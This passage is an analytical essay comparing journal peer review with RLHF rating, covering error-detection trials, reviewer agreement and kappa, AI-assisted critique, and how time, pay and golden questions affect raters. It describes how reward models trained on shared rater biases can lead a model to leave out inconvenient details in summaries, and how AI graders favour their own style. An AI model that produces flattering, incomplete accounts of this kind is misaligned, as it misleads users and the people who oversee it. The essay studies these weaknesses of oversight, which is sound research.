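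Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, found a higher rate under easier conditions. Twelve people with teaching experience each watched twelve teaching videos and scored them on ten criteria. They then saw an AI grader's scores and reasons for the same videos, along with a warning that the AI could be wrong. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, keeping only errors that a viewer could verify from the video. The participants caught 44% of these planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's sound scores, so unlike the journal reviewers in Chauvin's study, they could tell good from bad.

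The experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, but with only 26 planted errors, that difference may be due to chance. Experts also often noticed a wrong score without changing their own rating. This matters more for training, because the reward model gets no information about an error unless it changes the rating.

Unlike planted errors, apparent errors in a model's own answers are getting harder to confirm. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-examined 152 answers that physics benchmarks had scored as wrong, drawn from three sets of publicly sourced questions. They blamed the question, the reference answer or the automatic grader in 148 cases and the model in four. On physics questions that experts had written for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark meant to be very difficult, corrections and the removal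 of flawed questions raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 47% to 79%.

The physicists who did the re-grading could evidently judge the answers, given time and a reason to look. The problem was the reference material that earlier experts and programs had supplied. Fox and colleagues had the same problem when they hoped to use clinicians' notes as an answer key. All 98 notes they audited differed materially from the transcripts of the consultations, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A trainer who rewards agreement with such a key will sometimes penalise a model for being right. An audit of answers marked wrong can reveal these cases, but it will miss any wrong answers that were approved.

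### Giving raters an AI assistant

If raters miss errors because they read too quickly or don't know enough, a model that points out possible errors should help, and in Saunders's experiment it did. Raters who saw eight model-written critiques found the planted flaw in 45% of the misleading summaries, compared with 27% without them. On model-written summaries with no planted flaw, raters found something to criticise in 54% of cases unaided and 78% with help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms raters made with help to be valid, against 73% of those made without it, so raters weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

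In the OpenAI code study, raters who started from CriticGPT's review wrote more complete reviews than unaided raters did. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but included fewer imaginary bugs. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, which suggests that they mainly filtered the model's output.

In a harder task, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one of which passed the tests, and twenty minutes to pick it without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference to the contractors' accuracy, which fell steeply as the problems got harder. To find problems hard enough for this task, the team had drawn many solutions from the model for each one, but the critic wrote only one critique per solution. The researchers suspected that the critic couldn't spot the bugs because of this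 imbalance in computing effort.

Jain and colleagues built an AI rater that searched the web and judged the same Gemini sentences. It was right 87.7% of the time, well ahead of the human majority vote. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, though, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

When the assistant displayed its verdict, reasoning and confidence for those sentences, raters relied on it too much. When it displayed only search results and quoted evidence, they improved, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But as raters gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and some of the other forms of assistance became harmful.

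These results make the 45% and 78% in Saunders's study less reassuring. Raters who follow the same critic all pick up its mistakes. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged the danger that critics would remove some human biases and add new, consistent ones. Assistance could therefore raise the detection rate while turning random errors into systematic ones. None of these studies compared a model trained on assisted ratings with one trained on unassisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues thought that experiment would be ideal but too expensive.

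OpenAI has since moved on from CriticGPT. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's summary of the project, warned that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler and that even an expert with a model's help might fail on a very complex answer. When OpenAI later described a code reviewer built on GPT-5.1-Codex, it said the earlier research came from simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical deployment. The newer system can search a whole codebase and run the code, so it depends less on a person or model spotting bugs by reading.

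### Which errors expertise helps with

In manuscript trials, researchers plant design flaws and omissions in papers by human authors. Omissions can also make up a large share of AI errors, although people tend to associate AI models with fluent falsehoods and invented sources. According to Fox and colleagues, three published audits of AI scribes found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

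AI graders are especially bad at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues took pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error and tested whether AI graders gave the flawed note a lower score. Depending on the grader, they did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found the same weakness when AI systems reviewed manuscripts. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several systems. Each system caught between 30 and 71 of the errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions.

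People may not share this weakness. Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught false statements. But *For the record*, a review of the research on AI scribes, concludes that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify, because they have to recognise that something is absent. Expertise should help, since a reader has to know what belongs in a note to notice that it is missing. A list can partly replace that expertise, as it did for the novices using COBPeer. When Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, the better of their two methods caught 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6% of the sound ones. That detection rate is still poor, but the other graders could hardly tell notes with omissions from complete ones.

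Finding design flaws depends more on specialist knowledge. Schroter's reviewers needed to understand randomisation to see that it was biased, and code has similar flaws. In one of McAleese's examples, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "safedir". Its solution checked whether the file's location began with the folder's name, so a file in a folder called "safedir2" would get through. The code runs and passes every ordinary test. A security specialist would probably recognise the flaw at once, but someone with five years of general Python experience might miss it. Hiring better raters should help most with this kind of error.

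An expert may already know that a fluent statement is false. Anyone else can look it up, and Jain's results suggest that showing people the evidence helps more than telling them the answer. Hosking's crowdworkers could have looked things up too, but they mostly didn't catch the errors. Fluency seems to be much of the problem. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often gets a word wrong and produces a sentence that makes no sense, which gives the reader a reason to stop, while a language model's false sentence usually gives no such warning.

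Invented sources take the least expertise to detect, because a rater can search for the title and find that it doesn't exist. A specialist might notice sooner that a well-known colleague never wrote such a paper. If the source is real but doesn't support the claim, the rater has to read it to find the error, which again takes expertise.

Mistakes that no person would make are especially hard to recognize. Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes and found that two of them wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, recording what the patient said as the doctor's findings. A doctor who remembers the phone call can see the error, but to a colleague who reads it later, the note seems to describe an ordinary examination. Medical training doesn't help that colleague much, and may even hurt, because it teaches people which mistakes to expect from other doctors. Bowkis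 and colleagues warned that reviewers might not think to look for this kind of unfamiliar mistake.

Planted-error trials probably miss such mistakes, because the people who plant errors rely on their own idea of what an error looks like. An experiment on automatic checks suggests how much this could matter. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers with low confidence scores. Where the system relied on an AI grader, it withheld 70% to 90% of planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7% of all the wrong answers the model produced itself. It also withheld between a third and two fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so it was only slightly more likely to withhold the model's own wrong answers than correct ones.

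The OpenAI code study appears to show the opposite, because raters found the planted bugs harder to catch than ChatGPT's natural ones. But the natural bugs came from answers in which a rater had already spotted the problem, so the comparison left out natural bugs that every rater had missed.

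## How often reviewers and raters agree

A planted-error trial counts only the errors that the experimenters inserted. Agreement is easier to measure, because two people can judge the same work without anyone knowing the right answer. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike cited both the 77% agreement between NeurIPS committees and a 94% agreement on which papers deserved an oral or spotlight presentation, the conference's highest ratings. Both figures match the results of an experiment that the conference ran on its own reviewing in 2021, repeating one from 2014.

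### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the conference's organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, took about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and sent each paper to two committees that worked independently. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

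| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. That rate shouldn't have been surprising, since Cortes had predicted 25%, Lawrence 20%, and the median participant in an online forecast about 30%. People were upset that a different committee would have replaced about half the programme. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and committee 2 would have accepted only 22 of them. Most of the 74% agreement came from papers that both committees rejected.

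By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, that year's organisers, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, tested whether this growth had made decisions less consistent. The fuller report, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), covers 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%, and agreed on the rest, which is Leike's 77%. Once again, rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

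### Correcting for chance

The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Here $A$ is the observed rate of agreement and $C$ is the rate two judges would reach by guessing at the same base rates. Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by guessing, and 1 when they always agree.

Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them ($C = 0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$), so 77% agreement gives a kappa of (77 − 62.5)/37.5, or 0.39. The real committees accepted slightly fewer papers, which raises chance agreement to 64.9% and lowers kappa to 0.34. Kappa from the 2014 table is 0.33, so the conference's growth seems to have made little difference.

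Leike wrote that committees agree on accepting top-rated papers 94% of the time, but nearly all of that agreement comes from the 831 papers that neither committee picked. One committee picked 29 papers for the top ratings, the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. The 94% comes from the 5.8% disagreement rate in the 2021 report, although the report's own counts give 5.4%. Committees picking the same numbers of papers at random would have agreed 94.1% of the time, so kappa is only 0.08. Random picks would have had about one paper in common, and three or more about one time in twenty.

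Leike also thought the committees agreed much more than the people who compared AI answers for OpenAI. Those raters agreed with each other around 70–80% of the time on requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface, the kind used to train InstructGPT. The committees' 77% falls inside that range, so Leike's claim depends on the 94%. After correcting for chance, however, OpenAI's raters agreed more than the NeurIPS committees did on either kind of decision. Two raters choosing between two answers would agree half the time by guessing, so 70–80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40 to 0.60.

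How often people agree depends heavily on how different the options are, so raters who agreed more often than reviewers weren't necessarily better judges. A rater comparing a helpful answer with one that ignores the question has an easy choice, whereas a committee has to draw a line among many papers of similar quality. Kappa corrects for guessing but not for this difference in difficulty.

### Agreement about AI safety research

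Leike's plan needs people to evaluate alignment research written by AI, and a more recent experiment comes closer to that task. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an Anthropic model write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

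Before the discussions, two researchers who each preferred one proposal to another picked the same one only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the revised judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. They compared these judgements with those of researchers from the other discussion pair, so partners who had persuaded each other couldn't inflate the result.

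Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time. The selection made sense because they were building a test for AI models and needed labels that other experts would accept. But the 77% applies to comparisons that at least one expert found clear, so it doesn't measure how often experts agree about safety proposals in general.

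| Judgement | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accept or reject | 74% | 61% | 0.33 |
| NeurIPS 2021, accept or reject | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |
| NeurIPS 2021, top ratings | 94.6% | 94.1% | 0.08 |
| OpenAI raters, better of two answers | 70–80% | 50% | 0.40–0.60 |
| TASTE, before discussion or selection | 53% | 50% | 0.06 |
| TASTE, the 92 selected pairs | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |

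The researchers may have been rushed. The timetable in *TASTE* allowed roughly ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and a commenter on the forum post about the paper doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time would presumably have prevented some disagreements. Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts of the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work.

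Other disagreements look harder to remove. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they differed over how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Two careful people with unlimited time could still disagree about either. An experiment might settle the first, but the second is partly a difference in values, so calling one side wrong would be misleading.

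AI models did worse than the researchers on the 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal labelled as better 60% of the time, and none of the others was clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released about six weeks after Fable 5, scored 51%. If the researchers' preferences are right, this is a problem for using AI graders to reward good research proposals. But one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and a model with better judgement than that researcher would be marked wrong wherever the two disagreed.

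### Errors that all judges share

Disagreement sets a minimum on how often judges are wrong. If two raters give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, one of them must be wrong. Raters who disagree 25% of the time are therefore wrong at least 12.5% of the time on average. Their actual error rate may be higher, because two raters who agree may both be wrong.

Suppose raters compare a hundred pairs of trial summaries, and any two raters agree on about 75 of them. Each rater might have an independent 85% chance of picking the more accurate summary in every pair. Two such raters would agree about 75% of the time ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$), and the majority vote of a large enough group would be right on almost all hundred pairs.

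Now suppose that in twenty of the pairs, the less accurate summary reads so smoothly that every rater prefers it. On the other eighty, each rater has an independent 81% chance of being right. Any two raters still agree about 75% of the time, but each is right only about 65% of the time. As more raters are added, the majority vote approaches eighty correct choices but stays wrong on the other twenty. The developers would have no reason to suspect a problem from the agreement rate. McAleese and colleagues' audit of "flawless" answers similarly left unclear how many errors the raters had in common.

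Cortes and Lawrence analysed reviewers' scores with a model that makes the same difficulty visible. It divides the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{i,j}$$

The term $b_j$ is the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, $\varepsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's individual opinion of the paper, and $f_i$ is what all the reviewers' scores for the paper have in common. The model, fitted to about 6,000 scores from 2014, attributes nearly equal variation to $f$ and $\varepsilon$. So once the organisers had adjusted for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. In a simulation with this much individual opinion and three reviewers per paper, one committee rejected 37% of the papers that the other accepted. The real figure was about 50%, which Cortes and Lawrence consider within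 the margin of error.

They call $f$ the paper's objective quality, but it also includes any mistake that all reviewers share. If every reviewer added a point for a positive result, as Emerson's reviewers seemed inclined to do, that point would become part of $f$. Averaging more reviews reduces the contribution of $\varepsilon$ but doesn't remove the extra point. Likewise, fitting a reward model to more raters' choices doesn't remove a mistake the raters share.

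Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based on how many references they contained would be consistent without being correct. They also argue that some inconsistency is useful. Reviewers will make mistakes under any process, and if the mistakes vary, no particular type of paper is rejected every time. If one committee rejects an unfashionable paper, its author can submit it to another the next year. This reason for tolerating disagreement hardly applies to RLHF, where a single reward model usually scores everything the policy writes.

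Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 papers' review scores with the number of citations each paper had received seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention more than correctness, and the accepted papers' scores fell in a fairly narrow range, which weakens any correlation. Still, the result is consistent with the two committees sharing only three top-rated papers, and with agreement in TASTE being higher when a researcher saw a large gap between two proposals.

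Raters, like reviewers, probably have trouble telling good work from slightly better work. Early in training, many comparisons are between a good answer and an obviously bad one. As the model improves, more of them are between two good answers, so raters will probably agree less often on a later model's outputs than on an early model's, even if they are just as careful.

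## Time, pay, volume and stakes

Careful raters may agree less often as a model improves, but some raters work in conditions that make it hard to be careful. A reviewer might read ten manuscripts a year, usually unpaid and often in the evening. A rater may get through dozens of outputs a day against a timer. There is less evidence than one might expect that this makes raters less reliable. Conditions that would spoil a journal's decision may also do little harm to a reward model, which pools thousands of judgements. For training, it matters most whether the conditions make raters err at random or all in the same direction.

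### Minutes per word

Varsha Bansal of the Guardian interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate Google's AI products. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced her article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater had 30 minutes per task at first, but the limit fell to 15 minutes six months into the job. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. The reviewers in Schroter's trial took just under two hours per paper, more than seven times as long.

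But a manuscript is much longer than a chatbot's answer. The table assumes a 3,500-word manuscript and a rating task with two 500-word responses, since another GlobalLogic worker described comparing two at a time. The second and third rows use median review times from *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations*.

| Judge | Time per task | Assumed words | Minutes per 1,000 words |
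|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reviewers, BMJ trial | 108.5 minutes | 3,500 | 31 |
| Reviewers at three journals | 3 hours | 3,500 | 51 |
| Reviewers in an international survey | 5 hours | 3,500 | 86 |
| Google rater, before the cut | 30 minutes | 1,000 | 30 |
| Google rater, after the cut | 15 minutes | 1,000 | 15 |

On these assumptions, the rater originally had as long per word as the BMJ's reviewers, and the cut halved her time. If her 15 minutes covered only one response, she still had as long as they did. The gap is wider if reviews more typically take three hours, which seems likely. In SciPinion's survey of experts, *The current state of scientific peer review activity*, the largest group (41%) said they usually spend two to four hours.

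Total time matters as well as time per word, because some errors take one long check to find. At 250 words a minute, the BMJ reviewer spends 14 minutes reading and the rater spends four. The reviewer has an hour and a half left and could spend half of it adding up patient numbers to find the eleven missing patients. The rater has eleven minutes left for both responses, which may be enough to look up a few facts but not to reconcile the tables of a clinical trial.

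None of these studies varied the time at random, so it is harder to say how many more errors raters would catch with more of it. The indirect evidence suggests that extra time alone wouldn't help much. OpenAI's contractors spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code, and Saunders's raters had no time limit, yet both groups caught only about a quarter of the planted flaws. In Schroter's trial, all three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the first two, but their average detection rate was highest on the third. This doesn't show that speed is harmless, because the papers differed and some of the weaker reviewers had dropped out.

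A time limit can make people stop before they think they have finished. In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, evaluators had only 3 to 10 minutes per answer. Journal reviewers also face time pressure, and one interviewed for *Motivations and barriers to engaging in peer review* said that some deadlines "simply do not allow for careful reading and reflection".

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters short of time may fall back on rules of thumb and superficial features. Raters tend to share rules of thumb, so the resulting errors are less likely to cancel out over many comparisons than errors from random guessing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two common examples among the sources of error in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer fluent answers even when they are wrong.

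Suppose again that 30% of raters notice an error and pick the other answer. The flawed answer then wins the vote only if more than 71% of the remaining raters prefer it. If a shorter time limit halves the share who notice the error, the flawed answer needs only about 59% of the rest. Cutting the timer from 30 minutes to 15 could therefore let a mild preference for fluent answers decide the vote.

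Exhaustion might have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work changes what raters prefer. The reward model would then learn an average of their preferences in different states. If rested raters choose the honest summary of a drug trial over a smoother one 60% of the time, and exhausted raters choose it 35% of the time, an equal mix of the two chooses it 47.5% of the time. The reward model would then favor the smoother summary, and collecting more comparisons under the same conditions wouldn't change that.

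This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not measure the effect. They point out that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot answers. But the same person may do both jobs. Rachael Sawyer, one of the GlobalLogic raters, started by checking summaries of meetings and chats and ended up moderating violent and sexual material full time.

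### What payment changes

Most reviewers receive no money for their reviews. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, tested whether payment would help in an experiment at Critical Care Medicine from September 2023 to March 2024. The journal alternated between two weeks of offering $250 for a completed review and two weeks of offering nothing. With the offer, 50% of invitations led to a completed review, compared with 42% without it. Paid reviews took a median of 11 days and unpaid ones 12. Editors gave both groups a median quality score of 75 out of 100.

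That score measures how useful a review was to an editor. On the scale given in Maslove and Cotton (2025), *Effect of incentives on peer review completion*, 71 to 80 means the comments helped the editor reach a decision, and 50 or below means the reviewer seems not to have read the paper. A review could score 75 and still overlook the missing patients. According to the full report, *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025), editors scored only 205 of the 333 reviews. Reviewers also earned the money by finishing a review, so they had no financial reason to look harder for errors.

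Biology Open pays reviewers £220 per manuscript, but those who are late or submit a poor review get nothing. *Biology Open 2024* describes a pilot with 20 manuscripts in which authors received a first decision after an average of 4.6 working days. The journal then extended the scheme to most submissions, and its median time to a first decision with reviews fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 in 2025, its editor-in-chief reports in *Biology Open 2025* (Gorelick, 2026).

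Gorelick argues that the journal didn't compromise on rigour because its acceptance rate stayed between 33% and 35%, but reviewers who became worse at telling good papers from bad ones could still accept a third of submissions. The journal had also introduced a public rubric and begun publishing reviews, so payment wasn't the only change.

Older experiments had similar results. Cotton and colleagues cite one at an economics journal in which a $100 gift card cut the median review time by eight days. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* describes another in which payment reduced the median time to a first response from 90 days to 70, but nobody could compare the quality of the reviews. So payment makes reviewing somewhat faster. None of these experiments planted errors, so we don't know whether payment makes reviewers better at finding them.

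*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* raises the possibility that payment could backfire, because good reviewers who volunteer out of duty may lose interest once a journal puts a low price on their work. The paper mentions prizes for the best reviews as an alternative, which would reward quality directly.

Raters do get paid, but the amounts vary enormously. For *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia. Most did general work, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and normally earned A$6 a day or less. People with doctorates or similar qualifications could earn A$400–800 an hour, though such work was rare. GlobalLogic's Google raters started at $16 an hour, or $21 for more specialised "super raters". Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* reports that US raters at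 Appen, another of Google's contractors, won a rise from $10 an hour to $14.50. At the top end, Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* describes professionals who write scoring rubrics for AI models.

The workers on A$6 a day mostly label images and audio, so their pay is weak evidence of what RLHF raters earn. The Google rater, who earns $16 an hour, or about $4 for a 15-minute task, is a better comparison. A reviewer paid $250 for a two-hour review would earn $125 an hour.

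To test whether raters do better with an incentive to be accurate, Jain and colleagues repeated part of their fact-checking experiment with a bonus for accuracy. Unassisted raters were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters with an AI assistant did slightly worse with the bonus, though that could also be chance. Unassisted raters did do better with the bonus in the cases the model got wrong, where a human check is most valuable.

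*ChatBench* (2025), a study in which people answered questions alone or with a chatbot, found a small benefit from offering a bonus. Average accuracy was higher in a pilot with a bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of incentives in studies of human–AI decisions, cautions that larger bonuses don't necessarily lead to better work.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give a simple model of effort that helps explain what money can and can't do. The rater judges a pair of answers properly with probability $\theta$ and otherwise picks one at random:

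$$P(\text{rater picks } y_1) = \theta p^* + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

Let $p^*$ be the chance that a fully committed rater picks answer $y_1$, and suppose $y_1$ is the better answer. If $p^*$ is 80%, a rater who makes a proper effort half the time and otherwise picks at random will choose $y_1$ 65% of the time. The reward model still learns the right ranking, but with a smaller gap between the scores. If the other answer fools most committed raters and $p^*$ is 40%, the rater who makes a proper effort half the time picks $y_1$ 45% of the time. Paying for more effort then widens the score gap in favor of the worse answer.

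Random laziness in raters therefore does fairly little harm, as long as developers can afford more comparisons. But the model assumes that lazy raters choose at random. If they pick the longer answer instead, their errors are systematic, and paying for effort becomes worthwhile.

Money could also change $p^*$ by attracting raters who know more. There is some evidence from journals that adding a specialist helps. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations, although both trials behind this figure were at one Spanish medical journal. Paying A$400 an hour may improve accuracy more than a bonus would if it gets a statistician to read the trial summary.

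### What raters are rewarded for

A reviewer who misses an error normally suffers no consequences, because nobody finds out. Companies can check raters much more closely, but most of the checks compare a rater's opinion with somebody else's.

At GlobalLogic, according to Bansal's article, other raters judged the same cases, and those who disagreed met to settle the difference. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Such meetings produce agreement but not necessarily accuracy, and they destroy useful information. If one rater has noticed that a summary leaves out eleven patients and the other hasn't, their original split would at least reduce the reward model's confidence in that summary, but after the meeting the data may contain two votes for it.

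Managers also pushed for speed. GlobalLogic told Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in autumn 2024, to put quality before quantity. Within days, her managers were asking why a task had taken an hour. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

The raters also couldn't always turn down work they didn't understand. In December 2024, Google told contractors that they could no longer skip prompts they lacked the expertise to rate. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One super rater had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics without knowing either subject. Reviewers can decline, and they usually do. Using data from the submission system ScholarOne, Silverchair (2026) found that editors send an average of 4.5 invitations for each review they get. Many of those who decline are presumably busy, but the option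 to decline spares journals some reviews by people who don't know the subject.

Google disputes that these ratings train its models. It told the Guardian that they are among many data points it uses to measure how well its systems work, and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, GlobalLogic's raters are better evidence about the working conditions of people who judge AI outputs than about the data used to train any particular reward model.

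Silva reports that other online crowdwork platforms pay per task, and only if the client evaluates the result positively. Yang's interviewees often didn't know whether a person or an AI had assessed their work, and they had little right to appeal. A rater in that position has a reason to give the answer the assessor probably expects, even after finding an error the assessor is likely to miss.

The check that Liu and colleagues study depends less on a supervisor's taste. The company hides "golden questions" with known answers among the ordinary tasks and pays a bonus to raters who do well on them. In an experiment with 90 people, the team compared realistic golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The realistic questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better.

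Raters adapt to these tests. Someone well above the pass mark can put in less effort and still get the bonus, so raters tend to ease off until they are closer to the mark, where luck has more influence on who passes. Liu and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the remaining uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a little more than half. If raters didn't adjust their effort, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially.

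A more serious limitation is that a golden question needs an answer nobody would reasonably dispute. Liu and colleagues find candidates by selecting the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain, which is a sensible way to catch raters who aren't paying attention. But if the model was trained on ratings that favored smooth summaries, it might confidently rank the summary that omits the eleven patients first, and a rater who spotted the omission would fail the question. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts should filter the candidates, which would help if the experts noticed the omission. Even with correct answers, easy questions can only show that a rater is paying attention, so a rater who shares everyone else's weakness for confident prose will pass.

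### How far one judgement goes

Raters and reviewers differ most in how much they judge. In SciPinion's survey, 27% of 383 experts said they accept 6 to 10 review requests a year, the most common answer, and 18% said they accept more than 20. Reviewers handle fewer reports of randomised trials, the kind of paper Schroter used. According to *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*, 74% of 203 reviewers handled one to five a year.

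A rater with 15 minutes per task can complete 32 tasks in an eight-hour day. Sawyer described doing dozens a day, with 10 minutes for each. At 1,000 words per task, 32 tasks come to 32,000 words, so a rater may judge as much text in a day as a typical reviewer does in a year (nine manuscripts of 3,500 words each).

A high volume of work could make raters worse through fatigue, or better through practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists drift, a change in the same rater's labels over time, among the sources of error and recommends periodic audits. Bansal's raters complained that their guidelines changed too quickly to apply consistently, so some of the drift may come from changes in the instructions. None of these sources reports a trial that varied the workload and measured the effect on accuracy.

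Even so, raters see far less than the policy produces. InstructGPT's 50,000 comparisons supported about 300,000 training episodes, or six for each comparison. In each episode, the policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. Leike was right that people could have done this scoring. At 15 minutes for two responses, it would have taken 37,500 hours, or about 19 full-time workers for a year, and cost $600,000 at $16 an hour. But raters of the same kind would have brought the same preferences to all 300,000 responses.

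The ratio of six to one understates how far a shared preference spreads. Suppose that in 500 of the comparisons, raters chose between a summary that mentioned an inconvenient detail and a smoother one that left it out, and they chose the smoother one 350 times. A reward model fitted to these choices would score the smoother summary about 0.85 higher. One mistaken click that made it 351 would raise the gap only to 0.86. But the raters' shared preference raises the score of every similar omission during training, and after release the model can leave out inconvenient details whenever somebody asks for a summary.

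More raters can make up for slips only to the extent that their errors are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that shared working conditions reduce the effective number of raters. Statisticians have a standard formula for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two raters' errors. With a correlation of only 0.05, a thousand raters are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and hiring more can never raise that figure above 20.

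AI graders take this much further, because copies of one model are likely to make nearly the same mistakes. They don't get tired and they cost very little, as the experiment with Gemini and 402 prompts showed, so developers can have them score far more responses than people could. People often still write the rubric, a task that Advisor Perspectives compares to designing a bar exam.

A mistake in a rubric matters far more than a mistake in a single comparison, because it affects every response graded with that rubric. Writing a rubric is therefore somewhat like reviewing for a journal, in that one expert's oversight can decide the outcome, although a reviewer's oversight affects only one manuscript.

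Without an adequate rubric, a model used as a grader scores by its own preferences. Such models tend to favour their own output, which rewards a policy for writing like the grader. This lowers quality where a person would have written something better.

Many journal reviewers now use AI too. In Silverchair's survey of reviewers, authors and editors, 53% of reviewers said they use it for reviewing tasks, mostly without guidance from publishers. If two reviewers consult the same model, they protect a journal against errors less than two independent reviewers would. The human detection rates from the older BMJ trials may also no longer apply.

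### What happens after a wrong approval

A journal that publishes the drug trial with eleven patients missing has made one mistake. The harm can be serious, because doctors may rely on the paper and other papers may cite it. But the paper remains available for anyone to examine, and its authors may have to answer for it. Another team can ask for the data or run its own trial, and would have no particular reason to leave out the same kind of patient.

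Developers can change a model for all its users at once, whereas a journal that prints a correction has to hope that people who read the original see it. In May 2024, one of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above search results, included advice to put glue on pizza to stop the cheese from sliding off. Users publicly ridiculed the answer, and Google removed it and others like it by hand. One super rater told Bansal that the people working on the model "weren't really that surprised". The incident led to an immediate focus on quality, which raters said didn't last.

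Anyone can see what's wrong with advice to put glue on pizza. But a trial summary that omits eleven dropouts still reads well, and a user who hasn't read the trial has no reason to complain. If users compare it with the same model's summaries of other trials, those may not mention dropouts either, which makes the omission look normal. New comparisons from the same kind of rater wouldn't expose the omission.

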